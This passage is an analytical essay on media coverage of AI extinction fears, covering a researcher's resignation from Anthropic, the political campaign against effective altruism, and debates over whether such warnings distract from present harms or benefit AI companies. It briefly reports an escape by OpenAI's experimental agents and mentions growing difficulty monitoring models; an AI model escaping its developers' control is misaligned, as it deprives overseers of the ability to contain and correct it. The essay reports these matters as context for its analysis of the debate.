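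Donors who fear AI catastrophe spend money on the press. In August 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $288,000 for an AI Safety Communications Centre. According to a copy of the funder's record in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre*, the project helps AI safety groups with publicity and puts journalists in touch with experts. Readers should know when a donor pays a reporter's salary, since reporters may go easy on the people who pay them. But "embedded" suggests that the donors also control what the journalists write. To show that, the Post would need evidence that editors or reporters changed stories to please donors, not just a count of fellowships.

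Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation aimed at conservatives, received similar treatment the same month. More than 60 people loyal to Donald Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had helped start the group, and that some Trump allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests posing as a popular one. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, treated the question as settled and called the group a "censorship vehicle". Both accounts could be right about who founded the group, but its origins don't explain why Bannon, who is not an effective altruist, signed the letter.

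### Whistleblowers and a firebomb

In June 2024 the New York Times reported that a group of current and former OpenAI employees had accused the company of recklessness. The central figure, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him most of his family's wealth. The word "whistleblower" suited him because the terms of OpenAI's exit papers had been hidden until May, when Vox revealed that they threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the threat.

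The press has also covered people whose fear of AI appears to have led to violence. In April 2026 police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors said he had written warnings that AI would cause human extinction. Reporters soon found that he had posted on the public chat server of the campaign group Pause AI, which condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organisation. Some commentators still blamed campaigners' warnings, while Altman at first pointed to a critical magazine article about himself.

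The link to Pause AI was worth reporting, but it is weak evidence about the organisation, because anyone can join an open chat server. It is still a closer link than the one between the Zizians and AI safety, since this suspect does seem to have acted out of fear of AI. Campaigners who tell the public that a few companies may kill everyone should expect to answer for how an unstable listener might take it. The same is true of campaigners against abortion or meat, but journalists don't usually treat one supporter's violence as proof that their argument is wrong.

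### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. In the 2000s people on internet forums about peak oil used it for someone who expected civilisation to collapse as the oil ran out, and some applied it to themselves. Around 2018 it became the name of a meme, a drawing of a despairing young man with a cigarette. Climate scientists and activists also use it for people who think it is too late to stop global warming. By 2023 technologists who wanted faster progress were using it for people worried about AI, and the term P(doom) helped this use spread.

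The word "doomer" changed meaning when critics applied it to AI. Climate doomers have given up, and their critics say they discourage others from acting. Many of the people critics call AI doomers spend their careers trying to prevent the catastrophe. The label also covers people who disagree greatly about the odds, from Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of doom, to someone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction in the next decade.

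News outlets don't agree on whether "doomer" is a neutral word. Axios put it in quotation marks in the headline of Curi (2026), *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, attributing it to the president. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, used it without quotation marks, as an ordinary description. The people it describes mostly dislike it. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Lichtenberg's article, said that "the word doom is kind of silly" and that serious people in the industry were on record as expecting a potential for human extinction.

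### What researchers have counted

Examples can show that a frame exists, but to measure how common it is, researchers sort a defined sample of articles by fixed rules, a method called content analysis. Only a few such studies cover AI, and most predate the current argument about extinction.

- Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined 30 years of New York Times articles, from 1986 to 2016. Coverage of AI was optimistic two to three times as often as it was pessimistic, though fear of losing control had grown in the later years.
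- Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied 760 articles from six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice the share from universities.
- Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied 399 articles from five American newspapers, published between 2009 and 2018. Journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks but were more specific about the risks.
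- Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and found many that stressed danger.

These studies suggest that the press was mostly upbeat about AI until about 2022, and that companies had a large influence on what it covered. All four sorted articles by what they said about the technology. None measured how journalists portray people who fear extinction, and no published study seems to have done so. Without such a study, there is no way to tell whether journalists portray these people more often as eccentric prophets or as whistleblowers, or whether either portrayal has become more common since 2023. It would be fairly easy for two people to separately label the portrayals in every news story that named Coxon in September 2026, then check how often they agreed.

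### One resignation, several stories

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote, giving the end of the decade as the date. He said that executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press, but that he heard them "express fear privately".

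*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that the X post had over 115 million views by the following evening. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times the number for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. X counts repeat views by the same person, so fewer people must have seen the post than these figures suggest.

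Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that he personally saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported. NDTV also reported that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, a part of his reply that is easy to miss in other coverage.

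According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he was mostly in agreement with Coxon, but then published a plan to keep building. To paddo, this meant that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

Some outlets reported the story plainly. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) said who had resigned and why, and added that others inside and outside the industry had similar concerns. Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying that three of the company's researchers had now spoken out, which made the warning look like more than one man's opinion.

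Later that day, Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of Mills's article, as did an Indian newspaper in the headline of Kanchwala (2026), *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The word fits Coxon less well than it did Kokotajlo. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The closest he came to a disclosure was his claim that senior people were more frightened in private than in public, and Hubinger's reply supports that claim.

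Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. He therefore gave up shares that were probably valuable, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial stake in the industry, though someone who read only the headlines might assume he has none.

Fortune published at least three accounts of Coxon's warning within two days. The first (Fortune, 2026) placed him in a line of researchers, most of them from OpenAI, who had resigned with warnings, and noted that two current Anthropic employees had confirmed some of what he said. Lichtenberg then asked why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not. Forlini (2026) began the third with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon hadn't told the public what to do.

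He had in fact made some suggestions. NDTV quotes a passage about the possible need for a temporary ban on improving models. He told Time that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of powerful internal models to build their successors. Forlini's complaint is stronger when applied to ordinary readers, who can do little about either proposal.

Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* portrays the company as the villain. Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. The headline wrongly presents a prediction as a threat, but it is fair to ask why a company should be free to continue if its own head of alignment science puts the danger that high.

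### Was it planned?

A week after the resignation, Ben Goertzel gave a very different account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel had rejected the Singularity Institute's "scary idea" in 2010, while trying to build a general AI himself. He argued that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry with his opinions already formed and had chosen when to speak out, with support from a network. He accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

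Goertzel's evidence consists mainly of four links.

Goertzel says that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London institution that calls itself a college of political technology. Goertzel also says it has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.

He says that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. His source is the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and he calls the exact figure "online gossip at this point".

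**Career advice.** 80,000 Hours has for years told young people that they can do good by working inside the leading AI companies.

**Later plans.** Coxon told Time that he admired Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and hoped to do work "in that vein".

Coxon's own account of his plans is on record, but the scholarship is harder to confirm. A programme of that kind did exist. *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's record, describes about $4.83 million over two years, recommended in February 2022, for people early in their careers. The funder counted the programme as part of its work to enlarge the community concerned with the long-run future. The record lists no recipients, so it does not show whether Coxon received an award or how much it was worth.

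If all four links are accurate, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he worked on it, which would be a case of selection. An employee who became frightened on the job is stronger evidence about conditions inside the companies than one who arrived frightened, so Goertzel is right that a profile should mention any earlier worry. Mills describes the growing difficulty of monitoring models and the pressure to win as Coxon's breaking point, but doesn't say what Coxon had believed before.

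The links don't show that anyone planned the resignation. To show that, Goertzel would need evidence such as a draft that circulated beforehand, a payment or a message about timing, but he only guesses that the timing "probably" wasn't a coincidence. If the resignation was planned, it is also odd that the person resigning left two months before his shares vested. Hubinger's agreement doesn't depend on anything in Coxon's past.

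Links of this kind are also easy to find. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have funded so much of AI safety that many worried researchers will have taken their money. If half of them had, an investigator who looked into any two resignations would have a three in four chance of finding at least one such link, even if nobody had planned anything.

In late October, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the largest claim of this sort. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" that used three events to build support for a slowdown: an escape by OpenAI's experimental agents, which the company disclosed on 21 July; the "Pacing the Frontier" statement a week later; and Coxon's resignation.

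Much of the article traces the backgrounds of the people behind two nonprofits that helped organise the statement. Page Hedley, of Guidelight AI Standards, had used the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and had worked for a grant-maker that once received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had worked for an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls an effective altruist. Crawford is much better known as an advocate of faster technological progress, so Adler's work for the institute is weak evidence of a tie to effective altruism.

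The statement's organisers had openly named both nonprofits as supporters. They clearly took advantage of the July incident, as campaigners do after an oil spill or a mass shooting, and this is coordination in the ordinary political sense. But Wang doesn't show that anyone planned the events in advance, and nobody could have planned a campaign around the agents' escape without knowing it would happen.

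### The campaign against effective altruism

Officials had been saying similar things for almost a year. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who had listed hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. The following month Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* compared the movement to hippies who had wanted the United States to destroy its own nuclear weapons.

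Sacks claims that a few donors pay for much of AI safety and that they created the public's distrust of AI. Weiss-Blatt's finding about money and other evidence support the first part. The second doesn't follow from the first, because people may also dislike AI for what it could do to their jobs or their privacy.

The attacks became a campaign in the week after Coxon resigned, when Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development and technology shares fell. Scribner reported that on Monday 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media, Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". The Defense Department posted a picture of him with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under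 secretary at the department, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian" on Fox News. That Saturday, Trump promised to create an "AI Force".

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo, obtained by Axios, that began circulating in the White House. The memo, written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there, accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". It named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement. It also condemned abortion and veganism, without tying either to him.

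Axios established that the memo existed, what was in it and that it was circulating in the White House, but not that the adviser's claims about the movement were true. The memo exaggerates Amodei's role, whether or not one accepts his denial that he is a member. The movement grew out of work by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who started a charity pledge in 2009. Amodei had friends and funders in the movement but did not found it.

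The claim that this fear is a "hoax" can also be tested against evidence. Trump may turn out to be right that AI will never take over, but the fear is a hoax only if the people spreading it don't feel it. That doesn't appear to be true of a researcher who gives up shares, a company's head of alignment science who publicly admits to having no adequate plan, or the many researchers who gave such a catastrophe a real chance in the AI Impacts survey.

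Journalists drew different conclusions from the same events. In Semafor, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, treated them as a story about political communication, with effective altruists cast as the enemy. In Fortune, Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argued that the attacks were a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it could turn into law. They called the movement a convenient target. In a 2024 survey by its own forum, 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white. The worry extends far beyond the movement. In a Politico poll they cited, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

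Left-wing magazines attacked both sides of the feud between the White House and effective altruism. In The Nation, Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026) mocked Trump's conspiracy theory, then argued that the movement's real excesses were far worse than its gloom about AI. Futrelle thought Trump mainly wanted to protect a stock market that depends on AI spending. In The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) described the movement as Silicon Valley's excuse for oligarchy. It presented the feud as sudden, beginning with a "seemingly unprompted" post from the Pentagon. Futrelle's chronology is better, because he recalls that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had sneered at "defective altruism" earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions.

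These explanations of the administration's motives are mostly inference, though they are plausible and could all be partly true. The memo most directly supports an electoral motive. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil, and the midterm elections were weeks away.

The dispute never split neatly along party lines. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". On the right, Bannon had already signed the Humans First letter. By October Trump was calling people who held out against AI "THE ENEMY". In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that the government's technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights. The article appeared in The New American, a magazine well to the right of most Republicans.

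## Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms or serves AI companies

Critics of warnings about extinction from AI often say both that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing and that they benefit AI companies. Either complaint could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### The distraction argument

The first complaint has a simple form:

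1. The public, funders and lawmakers can pay only so much attention to AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take up a large share of that attention.
3. Therefore people worry less, and do less, about present harms such as biased software than they otherwise would.

In 2023, after two public appeals, AI ethics researchers argued that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Timnit Gebru saw such talk as a diversion by the same people who had put large sums into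 AI companies. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* contrasted "long-term imagined risks" with harms such as data centres' use of water for cooling, perhaps 360,000 gallons a day at a medium-sized centre.

That June, a Nature editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". Journalists made similar complaints after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, mentioned data centres and AI weapons. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the press was overlooking a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function.

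Calling something a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets, and the three steps above don't establish that. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answered Nature with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price suggested the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. Nature had not shown that the risk was anywhere near that small. But Price's rule only helps decide whether a risk deserves attention, and the AI ethics researchers' complaint was about how much attention it should get.

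### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best test of the argument so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. The second read about present harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

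Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second and third studies they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction for many tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
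| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline (P = 0.051) |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

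Of these results, only the drop of 0.42 points in the second study looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care much less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

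The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the evidence when it cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Someone answering a questionnaire can give every harm a ten, while a newspaper has limited attention to divide among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the harms or sign a petition, which is closer to a forced choice, but they based their conclusion on the separate ratings.

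The effects in the table also compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. On a front page, a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, so it is more relevant to compare them with the group that read about present harms. Participants answered right after reading, while the critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful claim than the article's title.

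Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when they dealt with closer harms, such as unemployment and damage to relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement. AI researchers don't seem very distracted either, since only about 3% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their main worry.

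### Funding and lawmakers' time

The experiments did not test whether talk of extinction distracts institutions, and there is much less evidence on that. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a common complaint among AI ethics researchers that the AI safety community has been better at recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in influential positions and attracting money.

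Funding for work on AI's present harms continued after the warnings of 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, had been $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, about as much as Coefficient Giving spent on advanced AI in the two years from January 2024. Nobody knows how much the foundations would have given if extinction had not been in the news. But donors who fear extinction would otherwise probably have spent much of their money on malaria or farm animals rather than biased software.

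Extinction did get onto governments' agendas. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, notes that European Commission documents on AI from 2021 don't list the collapse of society among the risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in a speech. Three of the four sessions on risk at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November covered subjects related to extinction. Tech Policy Press quotes the objection that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, raised there: if an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

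Lawmakers kept working on present harms, however. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, but doesn't show that talk of extinction was the reason.

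Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) They show that attention to present harms held steady or grew. This counts against both the first and third steps of the argument, because the total attention people pay to AI isn't fixed and grew enormously after ChatGPT. But present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings. Finding out would require measuring how legislators and their staff spent their time, which nobody seems to have done. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

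### The company-interest argument

The second complaint is about motives:

1. Warnings of extinction make a company's products look powerful, which attracts customers, investors and staff.
2. The warnings also invite rules that hold back smaller rivals or leave today's products alone.
3. Companies therefore have a reason to issue them whether or not they believe them.
4. So the warnings are insincere, or at least deserve less weight.

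Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay and discussed it in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. It means criticism that accepts promoters' exaggerated claims about what a technology can do but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists who believed the hype. A warning can therefore be sincere and still be criti-hype, but it is not criti-hype if the technology turns out to be as powerful as its promoters say.

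### Does doom sell?

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction could plausibly help companies sell it. Unlike the dangers of cigarettes, this danger makes the product seem more useful, because a machine clever enough to threaten humanity sounds clever enough to do a company's accounts. Serazio (2026) makes this case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*.

There is little hard evidence that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings multiplied, but as Swoboda and colleagues say, the success of ChatGPT explains both. When industry leaders called for slower development in September 2026, technology shares fell, which would be odd if the call was meant to raise them. Companies in other dangerous industries have also avoided such warnings. Kayser-Bril recalls that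 American tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril concludes that the AI companies' strategy is new. The contrast could equally mean that frightening people about a product is usually bad for business, and that something besides profit explains the warnings.

### Regulatory capture

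Regulatory capture happens when the rules for an industry end up serving the companies they are meant to control. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave critics some grounds to accuse AI companies of seeking it in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than start-ups can. That October Yann LeCun, then at OpenAI's rival Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for such an advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks said Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Both accusers had interests of their own. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from licensing, and Sacks was a technology investor serving in an administration that opposed strict rules.

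The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, SB 1047, is a useful test of whether AI companies want safety rules to prevent catastrophe or to burden small rivals. It was mainly about models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups had little to fear from it, and it would have been no use against small rivals. A company that sincerely wanted rules against catastrophe should have liked it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom's reasons for the veto included the burden on the state's AI companies.

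This is good evidence that the largest companies were not using fear to get whatever regulation they could. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) makes a different version of the argument, in which the danger is that the people building AI decide how the government controls them. The evidence against that version is weaker, because a company can warn about extinction to gain influence over regulation, then use that influence to oppose any law that would effectively constrain it. The evidence also doesn't make OpenAI look especially sincere.

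### Are the warnings sincere?

Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies should stop work and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued similarly that the executives who signed the extinction statement should have shut down their data centres.

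Newport leaves out a third possibility, that executives fear the technology but think, as Altman did in 2015 and Anthropic does now, that someone else will build it anyway. That may be a bad argument, and it is certainly convenient for people who want to build AI, but they could still sincerely believe it.

There is a good deal of evidence that the fear is sincere. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo each put valuable shares at risk when they left their companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, as Altman's blog posts and Shane Legg's 2009 lecture show. The idea is also much older than the industry and its products. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines improved.

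Alexander also cites the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, published in 2026, though most writers still use the 2023 results. Over half of its 1,580 respondents, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Companies also don't seem to want all such talk in public. In 2024 whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks.

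Alexander's evidence shows that the companies did not invent the fear of extinction, but it doesn't prove that every executive is sincere or explain why one mentions the fear at a particular time. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Musk by noting that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics accused him of spreading fear for profit. But Musk could easily spare the money, and he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause about two weeks after registering a new AI company, xAI.

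### Sincere belief that pays

The argument that talk of extinction serves AI companies is stronger when it does not accuse anyone of lying. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the insiders who warn of extinction mean what they say, but that their sincerity is no reason to believe them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants much more work on AI safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the warnings backfired and that their main effect was to make AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. Bristow and colleagues add that academics and campaigners can unintentionally help the companies in this way.

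Hiring could strengthen the effect. A company trying to build superintelligence appeals most to people who think superintelligence is possible and near. If it promotes the most committed, its senior staff will tend to believe that the technology is immensely powerful, and many will also find it frightening. They will all be sincere, and investors may find them more convincing than advertising. Selection also works in the other direction, because the most frightened people resign or refuse to join. Nobody seems to have compared the beliefs of the people these companies promote with those of the people they pass over, so the size of either effect is unknown.

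If this is roughly right, the number of people inside AI companies who fear extinction is weaker evidence of the risk than it seems. But that gives little reason to discount warnings from people outside the companies, and no reason to ignore an argument that anyone can check.

### Two arguments, and two political sides

Swoboda and colleagues' formal version of the distraction argument mixes the two complaints by including claims that talk of extinction increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates and helps companies steer discussion towards the future. They find little support for these claims, but a critic could drop all three and still argue that extinction takes up too much of legislators' time. A campaign to ban superintelligence could take up that time while costing AI companies a lot of money. Warnings could also help a company raise money without taking attention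 away from deepfakes.

The distraction argument can serve companies too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved more attention than speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint at the time of the British summit. If readers should discount warnings of extinction because they serve AI companies, they should discount what Clegg and Gomez said for the same reason.

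Writers on the left and right both argue that extinction warnings serve AI companies, but they disagree about what the companies want. Critics on the left mostly fear that the warnings will protect companies from regulation, and Lennard stresses that executives are getting rich while they talk about doom. On the right, Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, was suspicious of the warnings because they coincided with a push for new regulation, and the Trump administration attacked them for much the same reason.

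Both sides can be right only if the companies want some rules and not others, such as licences for the most powerful models but no rules on copyright or surveillance. Bristow and colleagues describe roughly this pattern. Comparing each company's public statements about extinction with what its lobbyists ask for on each bill would test it.

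## Whether the origin of a belief counts for or against it

Critics and worried people both often draw conclusions about AI from facts about the people who fear it. Critics look at how researchers came to fear AI and conclude that everyone else can ignore them. Worried people cite the number and standing of those who share the fear and conclude that the danger is probably serious. But a researcher can sincerely fear extinction, and gain nothing from saying so, and still have picked up the fear in a way that gives nobody else a reason to share it.

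### The debunking argument

The critics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers who fear extinction do so because of what they have read and who their friends are.
2. The reading and the friends would have made them afraid whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. So their fear is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They wrote that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then keep reinforcing that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might do terrible harm. They added that in the AI safety community, a high P(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment. The theory of TESCREAL also explains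 belief in AI risk by its origins, at greater length.

The first step is partly right, judging by the evidence on selection and deference. The second is much harder to support. Nearly everything scientists believe comes from reading and colleagues, including the belief that the ozone layer was thinning. For the argument to work, a critic would have to show that these texts and friends would have been just as convincing if AI were harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor give plausible reasons to suspect this but do not measure it.

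### When origins matter

Some critics go further and conclude from the origin of the belief that AI isn't dangerous. This is the genetic fallacy, judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but benzene is a ring, and other chemists could check that without considering the dream.

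The origin of a belief matters when people can't check a claim directly and somebody offers the belief as evidence for it. Nobody can learn the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20°C, even when the room is at 20°C, because it would show 20°C anyway. Similarly, if a process would have made researchers afraid of AI whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear isn't evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Showing that their fear came from such a process would only remove it as evidence, and people would still have to assess the arguments about goals and power.

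Two hypothetical researchers, Anna and Beth, are equally able and start the same degree in the same year. Anna's flatmate takes her to a LessWrong reading group, and Beth's flatmate takes her rowing. Fifteen years later, both work on language models. Anna puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and Beth puts it at 1%. If each had lived with the other's flatmate, their estimates would probably be reversed.

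Anna's 20% and Beth's 1% are equally accidents of their social lives, so that is no reason to dismiss only Anna's estimate. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed something similar about himself. He accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, as people who had studied at Oxford tended to, and suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

How Anna and Beth should respond depends on what Anna got from the group. If it gave her arguments that Beth has never met, Anna was lucky, like a doctor who happened to attend a lecture on a rare disease, and Beth should read them. If it mainly gave her friends who would have thought less of her for disagreeing, she should put less trust in her 20% estimate. Beth could help find out which it was by reading what Anna read without joining the group. If Beth becomes much more worried, the arguments probably explain most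 of Anna's worry, though a bad argument can also persuade an able reader. If Beth reads everything carefully and stays at 1%, both have some reason to move towards the other's number, because each has now met someone equally able who knows the same material and disagrees.

### The argument from authority

The worried side's argument has a similar structure:

1. Many AI researchers think that AI could cause human extinction.
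2. They are experts on the question.
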